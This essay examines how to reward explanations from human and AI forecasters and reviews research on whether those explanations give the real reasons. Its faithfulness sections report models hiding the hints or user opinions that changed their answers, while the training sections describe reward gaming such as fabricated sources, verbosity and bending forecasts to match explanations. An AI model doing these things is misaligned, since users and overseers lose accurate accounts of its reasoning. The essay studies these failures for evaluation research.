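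Private information is another problem, because a forecaster does better by ignoring an article that the other group won't have seen. Karger and colleagues propose using large groups whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the whole group misses it only 0.5% of the time. To discourage laziness, they also suggest a competition in which outside judges rate explanations for creativity, logic and factual accuracy, though this would again reward explanations for impressing a judge.

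### The choice of reader

Omar might trust Ruth so much that he moves to 70% as soon as he sees her number and never reads her text. His improvement then measures only her forecast, which the buyer already pays for through the accuracy score. An organizer can separate the text's effect from the number's by showing Omar the text first. Suppose he goes from 50% to 64% after reading the text and to 70% after seeing the number. If 70% is correct, 0.074 of the expected gain comes from the text and 0.008 from the number. If he saw the number first, the text might earn nothing. The organizer also has to remove phrases such as "seven times out of ten" from the text, or Omar can copy the number from there.

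Hiding the number also eases the agreement dilemma. Suppose the organizer pays Ruth for the accuracy of her own forecast and, separately, for how much her explanation improves the forecast of a reader who never sees hers. If she believes 60%, she expects to earn the most by reporting 60% and writing an explanation that brings the reader to 60%. She no longer gains by attaching the story for 80% to an honest forecast, because it would take the reader to 80%. Her explanation and forecast should therefore agree without a judge comparing them, although she can still invent the reasons.

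This depends on the reader responding sensibly. If Omar cautiously moves only halfway towards whatever a text supports, Ruth has to argue for 70% to bring him from 50% to 60%. Her exaggeration improves his forecast but misleads anyone who takes the text at face value. An unskilled reader may also draw the wrong conclusion from a good argument, or the right one from a bad argument. Test readers should also know about as much as the people who will use the explanations, because Parliament's budget record helps a newcomer but not a buyer who already knows it.

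Explanations can also persuade readers of false things. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that explanations written by language models sway both people's and other models' judgments of plausibility. In the tournament experiment described earlier, 85% of readers' updates made their forecasts more accurate, but those writers weren't paid to change readers' minds. Paying for improvement penalizes false persuasion on average, but it takes many questions to distinguish the penalty from luck. If explanations correctly move a reader from 50% to 70%, it takes about 90 questions for the average gain to be two standard errors above zero. For moves from 50% to 60%, it takes about 390.

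Averaging several readers' forecasts removes some of the noise. If three readers start at 50% and end at 60%, 70% and 80%, and the true chance is 70%, their expected Brier scores improve by 0.033 on average. The expected score of their average forecast improves by 0.04, because their errors cancel. Shared errors don't cancel, so if confident prose moves all three readers to 85%, adding more readers who respond to it the same way won't help.

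The organizer should pay readers for the accuracy of both forecasts, because a reader paid for improving would do best by starting with a careless forecast. Even if readers are paid for accuracy, when the writer's rate is higher than the reader's, the two can profit by having the reader deliberately spoil the first forecast and then splitting the writer's larger payment.

Srinivasan and colleagues suggest using a language model as the reader, because it doesn't need payment and can summarize what earlier experts have contributed. An organizer can also run a model on the same question repeatedly, with and without the text or the number, whereas Omar can't forget what he has read. But a model's training data may include the outcome of an old question, and its forecast is then weak evidence of how much the explanation helped.

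### Paying for movement

A related method rewards a writer for changing a reader's mind, whether or not the new belief is more accurate. In *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020), one language model predicts what a person will eventually think about a question, and a second writes arguments to move the person's belief as far as possible from that prediction. The first model then updates its prediction and the second tries again, until the prediction stops changing. The developers discard the second model and keep the first, which should now predict what the person would believe after hearing every relevant argument.

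Hubinger compares this to Katja Grace's "How to buy a truth from a liar", which proposes paying a liar whenever their information changes your mind. Paul Christiano had objected that the liar would earn more by splitting the information into tiny pieces. If pay depends on the distance moved, an argument that takes Omar straight from 50% to 70% earns 20 points, but releasing the evidence in an order that takes him to 80%, back to 60% and then to 70% earns 60. Hubinger proposes training the arguing model to optimize only for its current step. Paying for improvement is simpler, because the intermediate scores cancel and both routes earn the same.

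Market making doesn't use the outcome, so it can be applied to questions that never resolve. But Hubinger acknowledges that nothing corrects the final belief if people find false arguments more convincing. He hopes to reduce this risk through cross-examination, which lets the arguing model expose a lie by questioning a saved copy of the version that wrote an earlier argument. In the deliberation mechanism, by contrast, later experts can read an explanation but can't question its writer.

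Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version without a human. They prompted one model to give a probability and reasons, and another copy of the same model to argue for the largest possible change. The exchange ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three were within 0.2 of each other. Across five tests of factual, ethical and commonsense questions, Qwen models gained 6 to 10 percentage points in accuracy on average over their first answers. GPT models gained 1 to 3 points on four tests and lost 1 on the fifth, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got worse on four of the five.

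The comparison with first answers doesn't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of more attempts. The researchers also assumed that both copies would argue in good faith, so they didn't test what happens when a writer gets more reward by deceiving.

### Models as writers and readers

Two systems from 2026 train a model's reasoning by its effect on a second model whose parameters stay fixed. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, introduced TraceLift, in which a "planner" writes reasoning for a coding or math problem and a frozen "executor" uses it to produce the answer. During training, the executor attempts each problem three times with the reasoning and three times without it. The difference in its success rate is the uplift. The planner's reward is

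0.5 × (answer correct) + 0.5 × (rubric score × uplift).

The rubric score, from 0 to 1, comes from another model trained to distinguish good reasoning from versions with deliberate errors. If the executor succeeds in one of three attempts without the reasoning and every time with it, the uplift is 0.67. With a rubric score of 0.9 and a correct answer, the reward is 0.8.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved, compared with training on correct answers alone.

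| Model family | Code, answers only | Code, TraceLift | Math, answers only | Math, TraceLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3 | **54.9** | 64.7 | **69.2** |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 32.5 | **34.5** | 22.1 | **23.8** |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9 | **68.3** | 71.5 | **72.3** |

When Han and colleagues removed the uplift and simply added the rubric score to the reward for correct answers, the Qwen2.5-7B system solved 51.6% of the coding problems, slightly fewer than with no rubric. This is the most useful result for a joint reward. Without the uplift, reasoning could score well without helping the executor. The full reward also produced shorter reasoning than training on answers alone, averaging 136 tokens (word fragments) rather than 166, so the gain didn't come from writing more.

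Because the scores are multiplied, a planner whose reasoning harms the executor's performance loses less reward if that reasoning is badly written. If the uplift is −0.33, for example, a rubric score of 0.9 subtracts 0.15 from the reward, while a score of 0.3 subtracts only 0.05. If the executor succeeds equally often without help, the quality of the reasoning adds nothing to the reward. A planner could also gain uplift on math problems by including the answer for the executor to copy, because the math rubric has no equivalent of the coding rubric's penalty for giving away the finished program.

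TraceLift measures whether an answer is right. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a proper scoring rule instead, which is closer to what someone buying forecasts needs. Its models choose among options and give a probability for each. A frozen copy of the model assigns probabilities before and after reading a piece of reasoning. The reward is the improvement in the frozen copy's score, minus a small penalty for each token beyond a limit.

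The starting score, before any reasoning, matters less here than it does for human writers. As in GRPO, training compares each attempt with its group's average, and every attempt in a group has the same starting score, so it cancels. The starting score matters only when some attempts are practically empty, because those receive zero and other attempts need a positive reward to beat them.

The training made reasoning much more efficient but barely changed accuracy. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the share of reasoning that finished within the allowed length rose from 46% to 94%, and the average length fell by 65%. Accuracy on 2,986 held-out questions went from 80.4% to 80.5%. On a harder test, mostly pairs of questions that differ in one decisive detail, the share of pairs with both answers right rose from 53.3% to 59.9%. The smaller and larger models showed no clear change on that test.

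The length penalty explains much of this. When Zhuang and colleagues replaced the score improvement with random noise in experiments on an earlier version, nearly all the reasoning still finished on time. But the proper score itself made the probabilities match actual success rates better than training on right answers alone did.

Neither system produces explanations for people. One sample of StartLux-Decision's reasoning opens with "Need analyze policy. Need choose exactly one letter", and after writing this reasoning, the model raised its probability for the correct option from 41% to 99.5%. Anyone who wants text that improves a person's forecast would have to measure the improvement on people, or at least check that a model used in their place responds as they do.

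## Testing whether an explanation gives the forecaster's real reasons

Ruth can improve Omar's forecast with facts that played no part in her own, so his improvement can't show whether her explanation gives her real reasons. Testing that requires evidence about how Ruth forecasts, not about the budget. Asking her is unreliable because people can be sincere about their reasons and still be wrong, and language models' explanations often omit what changed their answers.

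### People who misreport their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which researchers changed people's behavior and then asked them about it. In one, people who were afraid of snakes watched slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The fake heartbeat sped up before electric shocks but never for pictures of snakes. These people then went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who thought the sounds were noise. But when asked how much snakes frightened them, their answers showed no change.

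In another of these experiments, by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own views. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write moved towards the essay's position. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. A forecaster whose belief drifts from 60% to 70% while she writes may therefore sincerely report that she thought 70% all along.

In the best-known case, shoppers compared stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost item about four times as often as the leftmost, but they explained their choices by qualities such as the fabric, and none mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer a plausible cause for a judgment rather than observe the process behind it, so their reports are right when the real cause is also a plausible one. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the common view of the stocking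 case, that it shows introspection to be untrustworthy, mistakes what introspection is supposed to be about. The dispute matters less to someone buying a forecast, who wants to know what influenced the forecast and could not have learned what influenced these shoppers from their explanations.

Later experiments had people explain choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) linked this work to Nisbett and Wilson's in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained the choice while holding the photograph. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants failed to report 87% of the swaps at the time, and some gave reasons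 that were true only of the rejected face. Researchers call this choice blindness. The experimenters also compared explanations of real and swapped choices on features such as certainty, specificity and emotion, and found no significant difference, according to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*. A judge who rates an explanation on such features would probably not notice that its author was explaining a choice they hadn't made.

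People sometimes fail to notice when a number they gave has been changed. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate faces on a ten-point scale and then explain some of their ratings. On three trials, the researchers showed participants a rating three points away from the one they had given. Participants missed about 41% of these changes, but when they later tried to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered number only 3% of the time.

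Some people who seem not to notice a swap probably do notice but are too polite to say so. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) measured people's pupils as they looked at swapped pictures. Pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person reported anything, and people often noticed swaps without mentioning them. This weakens the case that people are blind to their own choices, but it should not reassure a buyer much, because someone who notices the swap and explains the choice anyway is knowingly inventing reasons.

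### Hints that models leave out

Researchers usually test whether a language model's explanation is faithful by planting a hint in a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model answers B with the hint and A without it, the hint decided the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, credit Turpin and colleagues with drawing wide attention to unfaithful explanations in 2023. Turpin and colleagues showed that models interpret evidence selectively in their written reasoning to reach what look like predetermined conclusions.

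Models from 2025 and 2026 still often give explanations that leave out what changed their answers. Hase and Potts planted hints in questions for OpenAI's 2025 model gpt-oss-120b. The hints they used for training changed its answers to general-knowledge questions 35% of the time. On a set of logic questions, a second model that read its reasoning could identify only 12% of the answers that a hint had changed. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues asked two Qwen models why they had given an answer. When a hint had changed an answer to an exam question, the larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, mentioned the hint 38% of the time and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, 9%. When the user's opinion had changed a moral verdict, the larger model never mentioned it and the smaller did so 1% of the time.

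Karvonen and colleagues also found a close parallel to the stockings without planting anything. They asked Qwen3-8B to pick two television shows from a list of fourteen. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. The show was first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30 attempts.

Hint experiments can show whether a model admits to following a hint only when the model follows it, and stronger models follow crude hints less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this a vanishing signal. They note that Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. They instead change something that ought to affect the answer, which suits forecasting well because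 forecasts ought to depend on evidence.

### The counterfactual test on a forecast

Suppose a language model forecasts the budget vote from a file that contains a poll of members of parliament, betting odds and news articles. It reports 60% and writes that its main reason was the poll, in which a narrow majority supported the budget. An organizer can remove the poll, or reverse it so that a narrow majority opposes the budget, and ask for a new forecast. The model should make each new forecast without seeing its earlier forecasts or explanations.

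Two readers try to predict the forecaster's new forecast after a change to the file. Both see the file, the original forecast and the change, but only the second sees the explanation. A faithful explanation should help the second reader predict more accurately. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same comparison with a single predictor, which answers first without the explanation and then with it. The prediction without the explanation is needed because anyone can guess that reversing a poll will lower the forecast, and the explanation should get no credit for that. The score doesn't depend on the outcome of the vote, unlike reader improvement, which depends on it entirely.

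Let E₀ be the average squared error of the reader without the explanation, over several changes, and E₁ that of the reader with it. The explanation's gain is

G = (E₀ − E₁) / E₀.

A gain of 1 means the explanation made the new forecasts perfectly predictable, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative number means it misled the reader. Mayne and colleagues use the same formula for yes-or-no answers, but with the share of wrong predictions in place of the squared error.

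The table applies the test to the 60% forecast. The last two columns give the model's new forecasts if it really based the original forecast on the poll and if it copied the betting odds.

| Change to the file | Predicted without explanation | Predicted with explanation | New forecast if the poll drove it | New forecast if the odds drove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll removed | 55% | 45% | 50% | 60% |
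| Poll reversed | 45% | 30% | 35% | 60% |
| Odds removed | 50% | 60% | 60% | 45% |

If the poll drove the forecast, the explanation cuts the average squared error from 0.0075 to 0.0017, and G is 0.78. If the model copied the odds, the explanation raises the error from 0.0092 to 0.045, and G is −3.9. The original forecast and the explanation are the same in both cases, so neither rating the text nor scoring the forecast's accuracy could distinguish the two cases.

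The third row is included because an explanation can mislead by omission. An organizer who changes only what the explanation names will never find out whether the odds influenced the forecast. Forecasters could respond to this test by naming everything in the file. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* examines this tension between concise and comprehensive explanations across 75 models, and how far such tests can be gamed. Asking the reader for a number helps, because a list of ten factors doesn't show how far the forecast will move when one of them changes. In a less demanding version, adapted from the prompt in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), the reader says only whether the prediction will rise by more than 5%, fall by more than 5% or stay about the same.

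If a model says what would change its answer, the organizer has to make that change and check whether the answer changes. *Mind the Gap* found that the changes models name don't always change their answers.

One new forecast is not enough either. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating single runs as definitive, because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. If a model's forecasts from one file have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the difference between one forecast before a change and one after it has a standard deviation of 7 points, even if the change does nothing. Averaging 30 forecasts on each side reduces this to 1.3 points, but testing one explanation with three changes takes 120 forecasts: 30 before any change and 30 after each.

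### How well models explain themselves

Mayne and colleagues ran the yes-or-no version on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most questions described a person in a real dataset and asked, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon quit. The changed input was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five models, most of them also among the 18, predicted the explained model's answer to the changed input. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model being explained, a gain of 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies a similar two-step test with human readers as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

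Some explanations did much worse than the average. For between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

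Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, so they contained something the replacements lacked. But a model from another family that saw only the question and the answer could supply about nine tenths of the gain. A good score therefore mostly shows that the explanation is a good theory of how the forecaster behaves. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people who report their reasons correctly also do so by relying on a good theory. Such a theory may be enough for a buyer who wants to know how the forecast will respond to the next poll.

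### Training models to pass the test

Hase and Potts turned the test into a training method, Counterfactual Simulation Training. The model answers a question once with a hint and once without. Another model, the simulator, reads the reasoning from the first answer and predicts the second. Training makes that reasoning more likely if the prediction is right and less likely if it is wrong. When the prediction is wrong, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite the reasoning so that the simulator predicts correctly, usually by stating outright that the hint affected the answer. The training also weights reasoning differently depending on whether it helps or misleads the simulator, compared with showing the simulator only the answer.

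On the logic questions, the share of hint-driven answers that a reader could identify rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Across the hint experiments, a score that combines hits and false alarms rose by about 35 points. The training lowered accuracy by one or two points and didn't stop the model from following hints. In an example from Hase and Potts, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's donut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. After training, the model writes that it would normally call this unacceptable but will adjust its answer to match her view. Ruth would be doing the same if she admitted that she copied the betting site.

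The gains were much smaller without planted hints. When the changed input was a related question, the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even that gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, since the simulator also improved when it couldn't see the reasoning. Training on hints didn't carry over to related questions. The method also barely worked for hints against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. The combined score rose from 53% to 57% for these, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favor of an answer. This is a serious limitation for forecasting, where a good explanation has to mention evidence on both sides, such as the small party's threat.

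Karvonen and colleagues got worse results with more varied behavior. They searched ordinary conversations for odd answers, then had an agent edit the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function "randomNum" in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. The researchers wrote up tens of thousands of such findings as first-person explanations and trained the two Qwen models to produce them.

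Five simulators, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether particular edits would change a model's behavior. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help, while those from the trained models helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate. An organizer who tested only with a weak simulator would therefore have judged the training a success. The strong simulators already predicted well from the conversation alone, and the explanations misled them by citing confident, specific causes that were often wrong.

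The hint experiments show a similar fault. After training, Qwen3-8B attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where that opinion had changed the verdict, but also in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. The model had learned to report this influence whether or not it had occurred. The larger model distinguished the two kinds of case better, with rates of 61% and 31%.

This doesn't directly contradict Hase and Potts, who rewarded explanations for making the model predictable, whereas Karvonen and colleagues trained their models to imitate explanations. The material also differed. A question with one planted hint has one candidate cause, and a patient record has a dozen labeled features, but a long conversation has many possible causes and no labels. A forecasting file is somewhere in between, since a poll or a set of odds is easy to isolate but a claim repeated across six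 news articles is not.

A third design, *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026), trains one model to explain why a reward model scores one answer above another. Reward models score other models' answers during training. The explainer is given two answers and suggests a feature that may have raised the higher-scoring answer's score, such as a friendlier tone. Another model then adds that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passes only if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score, and training favors suggestions that pass.

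With this feedback, the explainers' suggestions passed in both directions 38% to 48% of the time across three reward models. On one of them, the feedback raised the best explainer's pass rate from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. More than half the suggestions still failed, so the method improves explanations but doesn't make any single one trustworthy. Because the reward model stays fixed while the explainer learns, the explainer can't raise its score by making the reward model more predictable, which partly happened in the experiments by Hase and Potts. An organizer could also train one model to explain a separate forecaster. Self-explanations had only a small advantage in the study by Mayne and colleagues, which suggests that using a separate explainer might not make the explanations much worse.

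### What the test misses

Reasons can overlap. If either the poll or the betting odds would be enough to keep the model at 60%, removing only one changes nothing, so a truthful explanation that names both will mislead the reader about the effect of removing one. To detect the overlap, the organizer would have to remove both at once, and a file with ten pieces of evidence has 45 pairs. Reasons can also depend on each other. In the "randomNum" example, replacing only "max" cut the error rate from 87% to about 17%, and replacing only "min" cut it to about 7%. The two drops add up to about 150 percentage points, far more than the original 87, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the mistake each name caused.

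Some changes make the file inconsistent. If an organizer reverses the poll but leaves in an article that quotes it, the model may discount both, or respond as if the file were a test. Mayne and colleagues found that an earlier method, which edited one concept at a time, produced medically inconsistent cancer patients, so they used real records instead. A forecasting organizer could borrow a real poll from another year's budget and adjust the articles to fit. Changes can also be so large that the reader has to guess what information the model has about something the explanation never mentioned, and that shouldn't count against the explanation.

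A forecaster can also change later answers to match its explanation. Starting each forecast afresh stops a model from simply rereading its explanation and staying consistent with it. But training can gradually have the same effect, because it rewards forecasting methods that are easy to explain, such as always following the latest poll. Suppose the poll alone implies 70%, while the model's best forecast from the whole file is 60%. Reporting 70% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01. If following the poll raises G from 0.3 to 0.8, then whenever the weight on G exceeds 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, the model gets a higher total reward for the worse forecast, with an explanation that is perfectly faithful.

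One defense is to keep the forecasts from changing while training the explanations. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change without a given part of the question. They used the model's behavior before training as the answer key and penalized drift from it. The answers still drifted a little, and where the old and new behavior differed, the explanations matched the new behavior 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. Without the penalty, the answers drifted further and the explanations described the old model better than the current one. So restraining the forecasts may keep them accurate and keep the explanations matched to the model's current behavior. The experiments tested multiple-choice answers, moral verdicts and refusals, but not probabilities.

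People are the hardest to test. No one can ask Ruth the same question afresh, because she remembers her forecast and her explanation, and may feel bound by both. Making her defend a position can also change her view. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that people start to prefer the option that an experimenter swapped in for their choice. An organizer could give half of a large group the file with the poll and the other half the file without it, but the difference in forecasts would show how much the poll moves forecasters on average, not whether it moved Ruth.

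The closest substitute is to have Ruth commit in advance. Along with her 60%, she could report what she would forecast if the small party withdrew its threat. If the party does withdraw it, the organizer can compare her new forecast with the one she committed to. This works only for changes that actually happen, and she can stick to her earlier answer just to look consistent. For forecasters who answer many similar questions, the experiment on imaginary bugs also suggests checking whether a stranger can reproduce their forecasts from their explanations.

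### When to pay for the result

An organizer can reasonably use G as a reward when the forecaster is a language model, all its evidence is in a file that the organizer controls, and the forecaster can't predict which parts of the file will change. The reader should be at least as capable as the people who will use the explanations, and should stay fixed during training. The organizer also needs to track E₀, the reader's error without the explanation. If E₀ falls during training, the forecasts themselves are becoming more predictable, and the accuracy score will show whether this is making them less accurate. A small weight on G is safer than a large one, for the same reason as with λ.

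Cost is a smaller obstacle than statistical noise. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $26,000 on 28,330 investigations for training, or roughly 90 cents each, not counting the cost of running the model under study. But making a few changes to one file gives only a rough value of G for one explanation. That is tolerable in training, where errors average out over thousands of examples, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether one analyst gets a bonus.

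The test works better as a spot check for human forecasters and for models that search the web or remember the events being forecast. The organizer can't remove evidence the forecaster already knows, so a forecast that doesn't change may reflect memory instead of a false explanation. One failed check is a reason to ask questions, and repeated failures are a reason to stop relying on that forecaster's explanations. A pass is weaker evidence because it covers only the changes someone thought to try.

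## Rewarding explanations when training language models

Testing a single explanation by changing the evidence can take more than a hundred forecasts, so developers who train forecasting models have mostly used rewards that take less computation. Some reward only accuracy and others only reasoning. A third approach, so far tried on models that judge other models' answers, multiplies a score for accuracy by a score for reasoning.

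### Accuracy alone

Damani and colleagues, who criticized paying only for right answers in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier term to that payment. Their model writes its reasoning, then an answer, then its confidence C that the answer is right. If R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R − (C − R)².

If an answer has a chance s of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating C = s, which gives s − s(1 − s) = s². This is highest for the most likely answer, so the reward encourages the model to give its best answer and state its confidence honestly. On the budget vote, "passes" at 60% earns 0.36 on average and "fails" at 40% earns 0.16.

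The log score would be a bad replacement for the Brier term because its penalties have no limit. A model asked who will be the next finance minister could name a cartoon character with 0% confidence and earn a reward of zero, which is higher than the expected reward for an honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

AlphaBet's reward is the negative Brier score of its forecast, plus the penalties for malformed output described earlier. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model forecast most events on several dates, for 3,965 event-date pairs in total, and could search only news published by the date of the forecast. On 230 later events, many with more than two possible outcomes, training lowered its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on the 0-to-2 scale. Its top choice was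 right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. On a second benchmark, FutureX, its Brier score fell from 0.612 to 0.528.

To find the source of the gain, the researchers saved the articles the model found before and after training and had several models forecast from each set. The articles found after training improved every model's Brier score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. The trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06 when both used the same articles, and by 0.035 when neither had any. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, which is hard to judge from a written explanation.

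One version of AlphaBet kept a notebook of beliefs and evidence from one date to the next. It scored 0.630, slightly worse than the version that started afresh each time. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because training didn't reward the notes for helping later forecasts.

Gao and colleagues have the model write its reasoning on a multiple-choice question, then calculate a Brier score from the unwritten probabilities it gives each option as its next word. They train the model directly to improve that score. They don't reward the explanation, and a penalty on drift keeps it close to what the model would have written before training.

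They trained four small models, of 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, on 4,000 exam questions. On 1,000 new questions, training with the Brier reward improved the Brier score by 0.068 to 0.080, on the 0-to-2 scale, and accuracy by 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points, compared with GRPO training on right answers alone. GRPO left models at least 99% confident in more than 60% of their wrong answers, compared with about 1% or less under the Brier reward. But when the task was to check solutions to math problems, the smallest model's accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

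Gao and colleagues also tried the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*. It did worse than their own method on the exam questions and had mixed results on the math, but they specified the comparison after seeing some of the results.

The method scores the probabilities after each explanation separately. If it scored only the average across explanations, one explanation leading to 40% and another leading to 80% would earn as much as two leading to 60%, even though a buyer sees only one explanation. Separate scoring gave better single forecasts in three of four comparisons.

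Better explanations don't seem to have caused the gains. Training worked about equally well when a frozen copy of the original model wrote the explanations. A second stage, which rewarded explanations for leading to better probabilities, brought no detectable improvement. But these were short explanations by small models, and reasoning probably matters more when a model has to decide what to search for.

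### Explanations that nobody scores

Training on accuracy alone can make explanations worse. The clearest evidence comes from reward models that compare two answers to a request, list reasons and then pick the better answer. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained such models by rewarding them only for picking the right answer. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Reasons that were only about style or that nobody could check also became more common. The models tended to write something like "the code has a logical error" where they had previously pointed to a specific error.

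This was not visible in the models' accuracy during training, when they chose the right answer almost as often as models that were also rewarded for their reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues think the models stopped checking carefully because relying on easier cues earned nearly the same reward.

Training can also make a model stop producing meaningful explanations. In some GRPO runs by Gao and colleagues that had little or no penalty on drift, a small model's reasoning collapsed, which they define as shrinking to fewer than five tokens or repeating itself up to the length limit.

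An accuracy reward at least doesn't encourage inventing an attractive story, because the story's appeal doesn't raise the reward. It reinforces whatever text helps the model forecast, readable or not, as the clipped notes of StartLux-Decision showed.

### Reasoning alone

Chai, Liao and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026). They trained DeepForecaster without using the outcomes of events. They had examined 150 forecasts by leading models on 30 Polymarket questions and found that forecasts with reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as those without. They conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. The result could also mean that the errors did little harm, but 30 questions are too few to tell.

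DeepForecaster searches the web and keeps a notebook. When it finishes a line of research, it records its current probabilities, the evidence, the searches it made and the searches still to do. The software then deletes the search results, and the model continues with only the question and the notebook. Each notebook entry ends a segment of work, and the final forecast ends the last segment. Each segment gets its own reward.

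An outcome-blind judge, the language model GLM-5.2, scores each segment on a rubric with five parts.

| Part | What earns points |
|---|---|
| Search | Looking for facts that could change the forecast, and stopping when results repeat |
| Evidence | Using reliable, current sources, and not counting repeated reports as separate evidence |
| Inference | Keeping facts apart from guesses, and considering how the other outcome could happen |
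| Probability | Basing the number on past cases, a market price or explicit scenarios, and changing it in proportion to new evidence |
| History | Keeping an accurate notebook that includes conflicting evidence |

Each part has three criteria worth up to 2 points each, for a total of 30, but the judge leaves out the last part if there is no notebook yet. U is the share of the available points that the segment earns. The reward is U unless the judge finds a serious violation, in which case it is −1. Violations include fabricating facts, distorting notebook entries, drifting to a different event or date, using a leaked outcome, and giving invalid probabilities.

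A reward of −1 for failure makes this gate stricter than a reward of zero would. Suppose a made-up source would raise U from 0.6 to 0.8 and the judge would detect it with probability d. Including the source raises the expected reward only if 0.8(1 − d) − d is more than 0.6, which requires d to be below about 11%. If failure earned zero, including it would raise the expected reward whenever d was below 25%.

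The judge can check a claim only against search results from the same segment. In later segments, it is instructed to treat the inherited notebook as valid because the original sources may be gone. A fabricated claim that the judge misses at first is therefore unlikely to be caught later. Training pressure on a model's visible reasoning can also teach the model to omit its real reasons.

Chai and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, on 4,730 segments of example research, after GLM-5.2 had screened out research with fabrications and contradictions. They then trained it with the rubric reward on 680 questions, once with GRPO and once with PPO, an older method in which a second network learns to predict the reward. The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale for questions that resolved after training.

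| Version | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Untrained, with notebook | not tested | 0.193 |
| Notebook and fine-tuning | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Notebook, fine-tuning and rubric reward (PPO) | **0.151** | **0.147** |
| Notebook, fine-tuning and rubric reward (GRPO) | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Rubric reward only (PPO) | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Rubric reward only (GRPO) | 0.179 | 0.162 |
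| Market price | not applicable | 0.134 |

The PPO version beat every other model in the comparison on both sets, including GPT-5.5, which scored 0.184 and 0.205 without a notebook. The market was still more accurate. Of the total improvement of 0.074 on the Polymarket questions, 0.028 came from the notebook, 0.031 from the fine-tuning and 0.015 from the rubric reward.

The test sets are small. If two models' forecasts typically differ by 15 percentage points, the gap between their Brier scores on 126 questions has a standard error of about 0.01. The rubric's gain of 0.015 on Polymarket could then easily be luck, as could the 0.006 by which DeepForecaster beat the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its gain of 0.041 on ForecastBench is harder to attribute to luck.

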